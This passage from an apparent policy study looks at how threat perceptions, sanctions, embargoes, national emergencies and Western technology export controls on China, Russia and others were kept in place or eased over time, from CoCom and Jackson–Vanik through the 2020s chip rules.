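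Mattes and Weeks found that hawks had a domestic advantage in beginning a reconciliation. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so the political penalty for being wrong is probably smaller for a hawk than the calculation above assumes. But respondents read a short scenario on their own, while a real president has opponents who spend months telling voters that he has given too much away.

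The hawk's advantage may also be limited to domestic politics. A rival government that already distrusts a hawk will be more likely to see a friendly offer as a trick, and may want a larger concession before it responds.

Reputation may affect members of Congress differently. Trager finds that party elites have an incentive to act in line with their party's reputation in Congress and against it in the White House. A Republican president can thus gain from making peace while Republican legislators gain from sounding tough, which would help explain why some members of Congress resisted the thaw with China in 2026. Trager also finds that presidents gain more approval from a foreign concession than from any other outcome of a crisis. A president who wants to lower a threat would therefore benefit from winning a visible concession from the other side.

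### Fear appeals over China

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China stayed between 45% and 59% from 1989 to 2018, then reached 84% in 2023. Members of Congress introduced six times as many bills about China in 2021 as in 2013.

Rosenberg credits appeals to the Chinese threat with legislative results. Senator Todd Young argued for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, by warning that the country risked falling behind an authoritarian power. Congressman Ted Yoho had entered politics wanting to abolish foreign aid, but he backed the BUILD Act of 2018, which created an agency to finance projects in poorer countries. He explained that his change of mind was "all about China". The threat gave supporters who cared about poverty and supporters who cared about Beijing a reason to vote together for the act.

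Citing a foreign threat to win support for spending is an old method. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower and his allies in Congress passed a large education bill by calling it the National Defense Education Act. Supporters of AI spending can use a race with China in the same way, whether or not they exaggerate it.

The harm was partly political. In the 2020 election Donald Trump and Joe Biden each accused the other of weakness towards China. In 2024 Republicans attacked the Democratic candidate for vice president, Tim Walz, for having lived there. A politician who expects such attacks has a reason to avoid even harmless contact with Chinese officials, and such contact is how a leader might notice a change.

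People of Asian descent were harmed more directly. Rosenberg cites a research centre's count in which anti-Asian hate crimes rose by 339% in 2021, and a 2023 survey in which nearly a third of Asian respondents knew another Asian person who had been threatened or attacked since the pandemic began. Trump had blamed China for the virus, but people also feared the virus itself, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

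The evidence that the laws passed because of fear has a similar gap. Supporters also argued that the CHIPS Act would create jobs and address a worldwide chip shortage, and there is no way to test whether it would have passed without the Chinese threat. The other harms Rosenberg describes, such as alienated allies and a higher risk of war, are mostly forecasts based on earlier cases.

Many Americans disliked China, but most did not want a confrontation with it. In a 2023 poll, 78% wanted their leaders to concentrate more on avoiding a military conflict with China, and 22% more on preparing for one. A president who sought better relations could appeal to that majority without persuading anyone to like the Chinese government.

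### Threats that governments underrated

Theories of threat inflation do not explain the opposite error, in which a state responds too weakly or too late to a dangerous rival. The political scientist Randall Schweller calls this "underbalancing" and attributes it to domestic division, when leaders disagree about the danger or a government is too fragile to demand taxes and soldiers. Britain and France in the 1930s are the usual examples. Mueller grants that Western governments underestimated Hitler and that Americans underestimated Japan before Pearl Harbor, but he thinks they later overcorrected.

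Friedman's theory allows for such cases, since it predicts a weak response when the costs fall on a few powerful groups. But a government will underrate a threat only if some of its politicians also gain by playing it down. In a country tired of war, reassurance may win more votes than alarm, so the imbalance of blame depends on recent experience.

Scholars of threat inflation also tend to choose cases whose outcomes they already know. Kreps warns that a theory built on Iraq alone may predict inflation too often. The problem is that if an agency warns of 20 separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, on average two will happen and 18 will not. A historian who collects only the 18 will have a list of false alarms, even though the agency got every probability right. This objection applies to Mueller's list of Cold War fears. It applies less to Kaufmann's study, because he compares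 what officials said in 2002 with the evidence they had at the time, although he too chose a case that had turned out badly.

In 2012 Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney called Russia the United States' biggest geopolitical threat, and President Obama mocked him for it in a debate. Rosenberg uses this as a rare case of a politician suffering politically for overstating a danger, largely because most Americans then worried more about al-Qaeda. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A scholar might have called Romney's warning threat inflation in 2013 and Obama's reply complacency in 2023. Judging either man fairly requires looking at what American officials knew about Russian forces and plans in the autumn of 2012.

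## Laws and sanctions that stay in force after relations change

Politicians have to keep talking about a danger if they want voters to go on fearing it, but most American laws stay in force until Congress repeals them. A sunset clause, like the one in the Caesar Act, makes a law expire unless Congress renews it.

A bill to repeal a law has to get past the same people as a bill to renew one. House leaders decide which bills reach a vote, and a majority must then pass them. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills by refusing to end debate. If Congress passes a bill, the president can veto it, and 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto.

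Suppose that 50 senators want to keep a sanctions law and 50 want to end it. If the law has no end date, its supporters can block repeal and the sanctions continue, but if it has a sunset clause, its opponents can block renewal and the sanctions end. The outcome depends on the end date in this way whenever 41 to 59 senators support the law.

A sunset clause is weaker in practice than in theory, because leaders can put a renewal into a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence act. Congress has also let presidents act alone to waive a sanction for a limited time or to declare a national emergency, which gives them wide economic powers.

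| Measure | If nobody acts | To get the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Law with no end date | Continues | Both houses pass a repeal and the president signs it |
| Law with a sunset clause | Ends on the set date | Both houses pass a renewal and the president signs it |
| Temporary suspension of a sanction or control | The sanction or control returns | The president or agency extends the suspension |
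| National emergency | Ends after a year | The president publishes a notice |

One chip-related control is currently suspended. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), it returns after 10 January 2027 unless the bureau extends the suspension again.

### Jackson–Vanik and Russia

The Jackson–Vanik amendment had no end date. Its sponsors, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, were reacting to a tax that the Soviet Union introduced in August 1972 on emigrants with higher education. A graduate of Moscow State University had to pay 12,200 roubles, about seven years' pay at the average monthly wage of 130 to 150 roubles. A president could still grant a country normal tariffs by finding that it let people leave, or by waiving the rule for a year at a time.

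Russia first received waivers and then, in 1994, a finding of full compliance. After that the White House only had to report to Congress twice a year, but releasing Russia permanently required an act of Congress.

Congress had little reason to repeal the law quickly. Russian goods already entered at normal tariffs, so hardly any American company was losing money. A waiver can prolong a law by removing the harm that would otherwise make people press for repeal.

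Members of Congress also valued the amendment as leverage. They linked repeal to Russian limits on American poultry, the piracy of American films and software, and the terms on which Russia would join the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 Congress released Ukraine from the amendment but not Russia. Both countries allowed emigration, so keeping Russia under it looks deliberate. The leverage was weak, though, because a president who had found Russia in full compliance could hardly threaten to raise tariffs over emigration. Congress could withhold only permanent trade status, which changed little in practice.

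Russia joined the WTO in August 2012. WTO members must grant one another normal tariffs without conditions, which the United States could not do while the amendment applied. Russia could therefore deny American exporters the lower tariffs it now offered other members. Once the amendment threatened particular companies' sales, Congress voted for repeal, by 365 to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. President Obama signed it less than four months after Russia joined.

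In the same law, Congress imposed sanctions on Russian officials whom it held responsible for the death of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud and died in a Moscow prison in 2009. Because the law penalised Russia's current conduct, legislators could drop a penalty for a problem that Russia had solved without declaring the country harmless. Congress could still respond when relations collapsed, and it took away Russia's normal trade status in April 2022, six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

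### What remains of the China sanctions of 1989

On 4 June 1989 Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The United States had sold weapons to China in the 1980s as a partner against the Soviet Union, so the sanctions that followed the killings began as a punishment for repression rather than a response to a perceived threat to Americans.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016), President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales, military exchanges, high-level meetings, foreign aid, export licences and American support for loans from international banks. Congress then passed three acts that continued some of these measures and added others, including a ban on trade financing by the Export-Import Bank.

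The president could end the restrictions without a vote in Congress, either by reporting that China had made progress on political reform or by finding that ending a restriction was in the national interest. The reforms included lifting martial law, releasing political prisoners and no longer jamming the Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster.

Presidents mostly used the second. By August 2016, all but two of the sanctions had been waived or removed by presidents or made obsolete by events. One suspended financing by the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, which insured and funded American investment abroad and has since become part of the agency created by the BUILD Act. The other restricted licences for weapons and crime-control equipment.

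Sanctions sometimes tightened over time. Bush and Clinton each allowed some American satellites to launch on Chinese rockets, but several of Clinton's approvals were controversial. From 1998 Congress required a detailed justification for each waiver, and in February 2000 the State Department stopped processing the licences. Clinton had also banned imports of Chinese munitions in May 1994, in the same announcement that renewed China's normal tariffs. Like the Magnitsky sanctions, the ban let a politician ease one measure without appearing soft.

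The arms embargo on China differs from Jackson–Vanik because China has not met the legal conditions for ending it. China lifted martial law in Beijing in January 1990, but it still imprisons people for their political views. Its armed forces are also much stronger now, which gives American officials another reason to keep the embargo.

### From the arms embargo to the chip rules

The embargo now helps determine which countries the American chip rules cover. The State Department denies licences for weapons exports to countries named in section 126.1 of its arms regulations. An older text of that section, *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from* in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives China as an example of a country under an American arms embargo. Caltech's guide to the section, *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes*, also lists China.

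The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copies the State Department's list into its own table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Under a note to the table, the State Department's list prevails if the two differ. China is marked in four of the five group D columns: national security, chemical and biological weapons, missile technology and arms embargo (D:5).

The licence requirement for sending advanced chips to companies from D:5 countries and Macau dates from November 2023 and applies wherever those companies operate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licence requirements for most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing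 Capabilities*. The 2023 requirement remained in force.

On paper, a 1989 decision about repression helps define the targets of rules about AI. BIS could target China without the embargo by naming it directly, as it already names Macau, which is not in the D:5 column. The connection may matter more for the embargo, because each new rule that uses the D:5 list gives officials another reason not to lift it. If a president lifted the embargo as a gesture to Beijing, China would leave the list, as Cambodia did, and the chip rules tied to the list would no longer cover China unless BIS rewrote them.

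### The European embargo and the attempt to lift it

The European Community's leaders declared their own arms embargo on China in June 1989. It was a political declaration with no list of banned weapons, end date or conditions for lifting it, and each government decided what the embargo covered.

By late 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, considered the European Union's arms embargo on China outdated and wanted closer ties with the country. In December 2004 EU leaders agreed to work towards lifting the embargo, which required the consent of all 25 member governments. Some of them had concerns about human rights in China. The United States objected strongly, and in February 2005 the House of Representatives condemned the plan by 411 votes to 3. In March China passed a law authorising "non-peaceful means" to stop Taiwan from separating permanently.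 Support for lifting the embargo collapsed, and the embargo remains in place.

A US president can act alone to end the American arms embargo on China, although it is based in statute. The European embargo has hardly any legal basis, but ending it requires unanimity. Both have lasted 37 years, so legal obstacles are probably only a small part of why they persist. Europe's attempt to lift its embargo failed partly because China gave governments a new reason to worry about selling it weapons.

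### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, an emergency that President Roosevelt had declared in 1933 was still in force. The act was meant to prevent emergencies from lasting this long. Harvard Law School's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and that Congress can also end it.

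Congress's power to end a national emergency weakened in the 1980s. The two houses could originally do so without the president's approval, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such procedures unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him.

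The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. About 45 were then in force because the president had renewed them within the previous year, and another three because they were less than a year old. Only one of the 91, the Covid-19 emergency, ended through a resolution of Congress. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that the drafters of the 1976 act did not expect presidents to simply renew emergencies each year.

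The oldest US national emergency still in force is the one President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages on 20 January 1981, but Ronald Reagan and his successors have renewed the emergency every year (Little 2025). The latest renewal is the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November. Its one-sentence justification is that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. Both statements are true, and those agreements created claims between the two countries that have taken decades to settle. But the same reasons would justify renewal for as long as the two governments remain hostile. A separate emergency, declared in 1995, covers Iran's later conduct.

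Other entries suggest that renewal is often clerical. The 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late. In 2014, Barack Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 order protecting an Iraqi development fund but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Part of the reason may be that a later order depends on the same emergency.

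Presidents have also declared emergencies to get around sunset clauses, keeping American export controls in force when the law behind them expired in the 1980s and 1990s and again in 2001. Trump renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025, seven years after the Export Control Reform Act gave BIS a permanent legal basis.

The United States also renews its sanctions authority on Cuba each year, under an older law, the Trading With the Enemy Act. Trump signed the latest extension on 20 August, and it runs until 14 September 2027 (Colon, 2026, *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year*). Letting it lapse would probably not end the embargo, because Congress wrote the embargo into statute in 1996.

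Some emergencies do end through neglect. Trump's 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid appears to have lapsed after Joe Biden took office, and Trump declared a new one in August 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Presidents have also ended emergencies quickly. George H. W. Bush revoked the Nicaragua emergency 16 days after the country's left-wing Sandinista government lost the February 1990 election, and the Panama emergency three months after its ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered to American troops.

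The yearly deadline for renewing a national emergency requires the White House to sign a notice, but not to argue the case again. Renewal has almost no downside for the president, while letting an emergency lapse can bring criticism. The deadline might have more effect if renewal required a vote in Congress, although Congress could also renew emergencies out of habit.

### Why Syria was quick

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, American sanctions on Syria at first continued as a matter of routine. Negotiators had already settled the text of the defence act that extended the Caesar Act, and both houses of Congress passed it within ten days of the government's fall. On 7 May 2025 Trump renewed the main national emergency on Syria, which dated from 2004. Six days later he announced in Riyadh that he would lift the sanctions, and he revoked the emergency on 30 June.

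The change happened fast largely because President Trump wanted it and could make most of it without Congress. Saudi Arabia and Turkey were urging it, and the regime's fall was plain to everyone, unlike a gradual shift in a government's intentions. Even so, there were arguments for waiting, including that Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had once commanded al-Qaeda's branch in the country.

Temporary relief also seems to have increased the pressure to repeal the Syria sanctions, whereas it reduced that pressure in Russia's case. A tariff applies to each shipment, so an importer of Russian goods could manage with a temporary arrangement. A company considering a power station in Syria would need years to recover its money, and a 180-day suspension offered little protection if the sanctions later came back. Syria's new government and foreign investors therefore still had good reason to ask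 for repeal.

Congress included the repeal of the Caesar Act in the next annual defence act, so the repeal did not have to pass as a separate bill. As with Russia, the United States kept or redirected some of its pressure on Syria. Trump used a second national emergency, declared in 2019, to keep sanctions on Assad and his associates, and renewed that emergency in September 2025. BIS's table of country groups still lists Syria as a supporter of terrorism, a label the State Department first applied in 1979.

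The table below gives the formal lags. The lags for the two arms embargoes have no starting date because China has not made the kind of change the original measures were meant to bring about.

| Measure | Change in the adversary | End of the measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency on Nicaragua | Sandinistas lost election, February 1990 | March 1990 | 16 days |
| US emergency on Panama | Noriega surrendered, January 1990 | April 1990 | 3 months |
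| Main US sanctions programme on Syria | Assad fell, December 2024 | June 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| Caesar Act | Assad fell, December 2024 | December 2025 | 1 year and 10 days |
| 1998 US emergency on Yugoslavia | Slobodan Milošević lost power, October 2000 | May 2003 | 2 years and 8 months |
| Jackson–Vanik for Russia | Soviet Union dissolved, December 1991 | December 2012 | 21 years (6 months in tariffs) |
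| 1979 US emergency on Iran | Hostages released, January 1981 | Still in force | Almost 46 years so far |
| US arms embargo on China | None that meets the law's conditions | Still in force | Not measurable |
| EU arms embargo on China | None that all members accepted | Still in force | Not measurable |

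## How Western technology export controls responded to earlier changes

Officials revise the lists of goods and countries covered by technology controls every few years, so these controls provide many more dates to measure than a statute such as the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which has a single date of repeal. The longest record comes from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist states from 1949 to 1994. In that time the United States went from fighting China in the Korean War to treating it almost as a partner, and the Soviet Union dissolved.

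### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes a staff of about 20 in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, where delegates met every week. Membership grew to 17 countries, made up of Japan, Australia and every NATO member except Iceland. The members kept three lists of controlled goods, covering nuclear equipment, weapons, and "dual-use" industrial goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They argued most about the industrial list.

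Suppose a French company in the 1970s wanted to sell China a computer on CoCom's industrial list. It would apply to the French government for a licence, and France would ask the other members for an exception. Under the rules, a single objection would block the sale, although CoCom could not punish a member that went ahead anyway. If nobody objected, France would issue the licence under its own law.

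The members also had to agree unanimously to add an item to a list or remove one, so one government could keep an outdated item there for years. The others could get around this by requesting exceptions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, reports that they requested thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. Like the tariff waivers for Russia, the exceptions weakened the controls in practice while leaving the lists in place.

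The United States controlled many items that CoCom did not. Wallerstein and Snyder note in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that legislators still thought of peacetime controls as temporary when they passed the Export Control Act of 1949. Congress renewed the act seven times between 1951 and 1965. In 1969 it passed a replacement that gave more weight to trade and changed "Control" in the title to "Administration".

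### China, from the strictest treatment to the green line

In 1950 the United States persuaded CoCom to apply American controls to China, and by the end of that year the United States had stopped almost all of its own exports there. In 1952 the allies set up a separate China Committee, CHINCOM, with much stricter rules than those for the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential" (Lee 1985, *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*). The allies abandoned the differential in 1957, but the United States kept its own embargo.

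Gong (2025) found in *Computers for China*, which draws on Japanese, American, Chinese and British archives, that CHINCOM's members had abolished its special list by 1958 but kept the committee until January 1972. At the end of the 1960s, CoCom's members created a second, smaller differential between China and the Soviet Union. To hinder Chinese nuclear tests, they stopped processing licences for 42 items bound for China, while making the same items easier to sell to the Soviet Union.

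President Nixon lifted the American embargo in April 1971, ten months before he visited Beijing. He wanted to send China a friendly signal and to calm allies who resented American rules that were far stricter than CoCom's. In March 1974 he applied the same limits to American computer sales to China and the Soviet Union. By March 1975 CoCom had removed 41 of the 42 items from its differential, leaving only computers.

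China was still testing nuclear weapons, which had been the reason for the 42-item list. In Singer's terms, its capability had not fallen. Washington had lowered its estimate of Chinese intent, and Japanese and European companies wanted the Chinese market.

Presidents Ford and Carter then held China to the same standard as the Soviet Union, because they did not want to damage relations with Moscow. Gong follows one sale through this period. In May 1975 the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data applied to sell China a Cyber 172 computer to process data from oil surveys. Washington wanted safeguards against military use, but the Chinese would not accept strict inspections. The company offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months, and the Chinese agreed but did not promise unrestricted access to the machine. The United States dropped its objection in October 1976,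 a month after Mao Zedong died, and officials described this as a gesture of support for China's new leaders. The computer arrived in September 1979, more than four years after the application.

The policy of equal treatment ended in 1979. Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations in January, and in August Vice President Walter Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several advanced technologies. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. In April 1980 the Commerce Department moved China from the country group it shared with the Soviet Union into its own. Lee thought this looked symbolic at first because applications still went through the same reviews. But Carter's officials also began to approve civilian goods with possible military uses unless somebody could show a reason to refuse.

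In November 1983 the Commerce Department moved China again, into the same group as western Europe and non-communist Asia, but kept some restrictions. Officials sorted applications into three zones. They approved "green" applications routinely, without consulting other departments, and judged "yellow" ones case by case. The "red" zone held the most advanced technology, which the United States would not sell even to its closest allies. The Commerce Secretary estimated that 75% of exports to China were in the green zone.

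The upper limit of the routine category, which became known as the green line, was generous. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* estimated that 70% of the foreign sales covered by American export controls in 1985 involved technology below it. In the first quarter of 1983 the Commerce Department approved 555 technology exports to China, worth $61 million. A year later it approved 1,163, worth $315 million.

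The officials had also changed their test for a product, from whether it might add significantly to China's military potential to whether China might pass it on to a hostile country such as North Korea. They still refused goods with direct military uses, such as equipment for gathering intelligence. CoCom then agreed to ease some exports to China in December 1985, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cocom agrees to ease some export to China* (1985).

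| Step | Date | Time after Nixon's visit (February 1972) | Time after diplomatic relations (January 1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States lifts its embargo | April 1971 | 10 months before | – |
| CoCom abolishes CHINCOM | January 1972 | 1 month before | – |
| CoCom has removed 41 of 42 special items | March 1975 | 3 years 1 month | – |
| China leaves the Soviet country group | April 1980 | 8 years 2 months | 1 year 3 months |
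| China joins the non-communist group | November 1983 | 11 years 9 months | 4 years 10 months |
| CoCom eases controls on China | December 1985 | 13 years 10 months | 6 years 11 months |

The lag depends on which change the controls were supposed to match. If Nixon's visit showed that China was no more dangerous than the Soviet Union, CoCom took about three years to act on that for everything except computers. Lee dates the end of the American differential to the Export Administration Act of September 1979, which implies a lag of seven and a half years. The two dates probably differ because of the usual difference between policy and formal rules, since the regulations under the 1979 act put China in the Soviet group.

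China's better treatment after 1980 was a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Four months after the invasion, the Commerce Department began treating China separately from the Soviet Union in its export controls. China had done little in those months to earn the change, but American officials had come to see it as a useful counterweight to Moscow.

*Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said that China might become a constructive partner or take a different course. On 5 June 1989, the day after the killings around Tiananmen Square, President Bush suspended arms sales. Easing the controls on China had taken more than a decade of small steps, but Bush could reverse the trend in a day because he needed nobody else's consent.

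The reversal was only partial. FCO (1992), a file from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, shows that China still had the green line three years later. By then CoCom had relaxed its lists for everyone, which narrowed China's advantage, and the United States proposed to end it by treating the former Soviet republics better. A British official objected that the American motive was political rather than strategic, but Britain also had an interest in looser controls on China, which would help Hong Kong, then a British colony. China had gained its preference when the Soviet Union looked more dangerous, and soon after the Soviet Union disappeared, Washington wanted to end it.

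### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members began to relax the rules for the Soviet bloc before the Soviet Union dissolved. In May 1991 they agreed to lift controls on goods that buyers could easily get outside CoCom, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998). In mid-1993 the United States proposed replacing CoCom with a broader body. On 16 November 1993 the members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994, two years and three months after the Soviet dissolution.

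The new body was not ready, and for another two years and three months, a period some called "NoCom", governments went on applying CoCom's rules at their own discretion. This was a deliberate choice, at least in Washington. Lynn Davis, the State Department official responsible, told Congress in early 1994 that the administration had preferred "an orderly transition" over scrapping CoCom's arrangements, and that it wanted the new body to deal with regional arms build-ups. Her testimony is good evidence under the test for hedging because she gave it while the decision was fresh.

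Much of the delay came from disagreement over Russia. The United States wanted Moscow to give up contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and at one point reportedly proposed going ahead without Russia. European governments thought a body that excluded Russia would be ineffective, and Washington gave way in June 1995. At the first full meeting, in April 1996, Russia objected to telling other members promptly when it sold something they had refused to sell. It accepted the rule in July, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had negotiated, on 12 July 1996.

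| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 | 33 at its founding, including Russia |
| Targets | Communist states | None named |
| Lists | Nuclear, weapons, industrial | Weapons, and dual-use goods at several levels of sensitivity |
| Decision on a sale | All members must agree | Each government decides alone |
| Notice to other members | Before the sale | Within 60 days of licensing a dual-use item that another member had refused in the past three years |

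Lipson asks why CoCom's members built a new organisation instead of reforming CoCom, as NATO's members reformed their alliance. CoCom had already begun to shift its attention to the spread of weapons to other countries. He finds that governments worried about losing export business, believed the controls were holding back market reform in the former communist states, and thought the United States dominated CoCom. The US government had also concluded that the embargo was making it harder for Russia to turn arms factories to civilian work. Former targets saw CoCom as a relic of the Cold War, which made it an awkward organisation for them to join.

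The members still wanted some controls, because inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War had found how far Iraq had got with imported technology. Lipson tests three explanations for the form the controls took. A common enemy can't explain it, since the members could not agree on whom to restrict. Bargaining over trade explains part of it, because access to Western technology was a strong reason to join. He gives shared norms more weight than most security scholars would. Governments had come to think that a responsible state controls dangerous exports, and that an international body should be open to any country that meets its standards.

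Norms explain the broad membership and the absence of a list of enemies well, but they are less necessary to explain why the control lists survived. Officials already had the lists, licensing offices knew how to apply them, and negotiators would have needed years to write new ones. In Wallander's terms, the lists were a general asset, while the veto was useful only as long as members agreed on an adversary.

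The new body's openness made it less effective. Only half the members reported their dual-use exports in the first voluntary exchange of information, in September 1996, although more took part the following March. Lind and Mastanduno add that after relations between Russia and the West deteriorated, Russia obstructed updates to the lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. Western governments could change how they described Russia, but they had already made it a member of a body that works by consensus.

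### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

Computers had been the last item in the China differential, and after the Cold War they became the main subject of dispute. Weapons designers can use a fast computer to simulate a nuclear explosion without a test. American officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export computers above a set speed.

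A fixed limit of this kind becomes stricter as computers get faster. If a government sets the limit at ten times the speed of an ordinary office computer, and ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they will reach the limit in about five years and the unchanged rule will cover office equipment. By 1993, American workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers use, had reached the limit of 195 MTOPS that the Bush administration had applied to supercomputers.

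That autumn, as Johnston reports, Clinton's officials decided that only machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more would count as supercomputers. On the assumption above, a tenfold rise equals five years of progress, so the change probably went further than keeping the old rule up to date. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency won a cut in the export limit to 1,500 in February 1994. In October 1995 the administration loosened the rules again and sorted countries into four tiers:

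| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NATO allies, Japan, Australia | No controls |
| 2 | Eastern Europe, South and Central America | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 for military users and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq | No exports |

Within four years of the Soviet Union's dissolution, Moscow's former allies had moved into the second tier of US export controls. Russia remained in the third, with other countries that had nuclear weapons or that Washington suspected of spreading them. The old reason for controlling exports to Russia was that it led a hostile bloc. The administration had replaced this with a narrower concern about Russia's weapons laboratories.

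Industry had lobbied hard for both changes, and Clinton had strong support among California's technology companies. The 1995 rules let exporters judge for themselves whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that his ministry had bought several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory. The machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military users. The company said its customer had described the work as environmental science, but the laboratory's website mentioned nuclear explosives, and the Commerce Department had listed it as a weapons design centre in a 1995 directory. Two months later a senior Commerce official testified that China had 47 American-made supercomputers.

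In November 1997 Congress tightened the rules in the annual defence act. In January 1998 the Commerce Department published draft regulations on checking who was using the machines, which critics thought too weak. A special committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, then investigated the transfer of American technology to China. Its 1999 Cox Report accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs, and noted that a 1995 executive order had cut the maximum licence processing time from 120 days to 90. After that, a president who wanted to raise a threshold had to expect to be accused of arming China.

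### Selling and innovating, or holding on

The two sides in these disputes disagreed about how the United States stays ahead. Meijer calls them the Run Faster coalition and the Control Hawks, as Alter explains in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* (2025), a review of Meijer's book *Trading with the Enemy* (2016). The book studies American controls on China after 1979 using 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables.

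The Run Faster coalition wanted narrower controls for security reasons. In Meijer's summary, it argued that the armed forces depend on a strong technology industry, which needs exports. A company that can sell last year's computer abroad has more money to develop next year's. Businesses also wanted narrower controls, mostly for profit. The Control Hawks were mainly in Congress, with allies in research institutes and among career and former Pentagon officials. They thought each sale brought a rival closer to parity.

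Supporters of trade and supporters of controls both cited India's attempt to buy a Cray supercomputer in 1990. American officials were still reviewing the licence when India built its own machine, and the deal collapsed in 1993. Supporters of trade said the delay had lost a sale and created a competitor, while supporters of controls said it had slowed India's secret nuclear weapons work. Nobody could show how long that work would have taken with the American machine, so the case could not settle the argument.

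Evidence from the satellite industry favours the Run Faster side more clearly. Lind and Mastanduno report that strict American controls led foreign companies to redesign their products without American parts, and that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. But market share measures only the commercial harm from the controls, and their benefit is harder to observe. One Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics.

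Meijer concludes that the United States can no longer contain China's military technology as it contained the Soviet Union's. In *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* he attributes this to weaker international controls, the worldwide spread of commercial technology, China's own progress and American companies' interest in the Chinese market. Alter doubts that the Run Faster argument was new, because critics had already made the case against unilateral controls in the 1960s. She also objects that Meijer's description of a pro-trade camp makes anyone who disagrees with the hawks seem to put profit above security.

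### Whether controls always expand

Lind and Mastanduno argue that technology controls start narrow and grow, for three reasons. First, military and civilian industry overlap, so officials who begin with weapons move on to the knowledge and machines used to make them. In 1976 an influential report to the Pentagon recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as products, and argued that even commercial computers would help the Soviet Union learn to use advanced technology. Second, presidents tighten controls to punish behaviour that has little to do with the goods. Carter and Reagan did so over the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the repression in Poland. Third, members of Congress attack officials for embarrassing sales, so officials find it safer to control too much than too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted to keep restricting personal computers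 that anybody could buy in many countries.

Export controls do not inevitably grow, as the record from 1971 to 1995 shows. CoCom dropped most of the second China differential within a few years, and it lost its veto and its named enemies after the Soviet collapse. The Clinton administration raised the computer threshold tenfold in a single step. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom settled on a narrow embargo in the 1960s and that its discipline weakened in the 1970s as members asked for more exceptions.

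Their three reasons all depend on an adversary that worries people. A rival's civilian factories matter to export officials only if they fear its army, and a politician gains little by attacking sales to a country voters no longer think about. Without such an adversary, companies that were losing sales faced less resistance, as Friedman's account of concentrated costs would predict.

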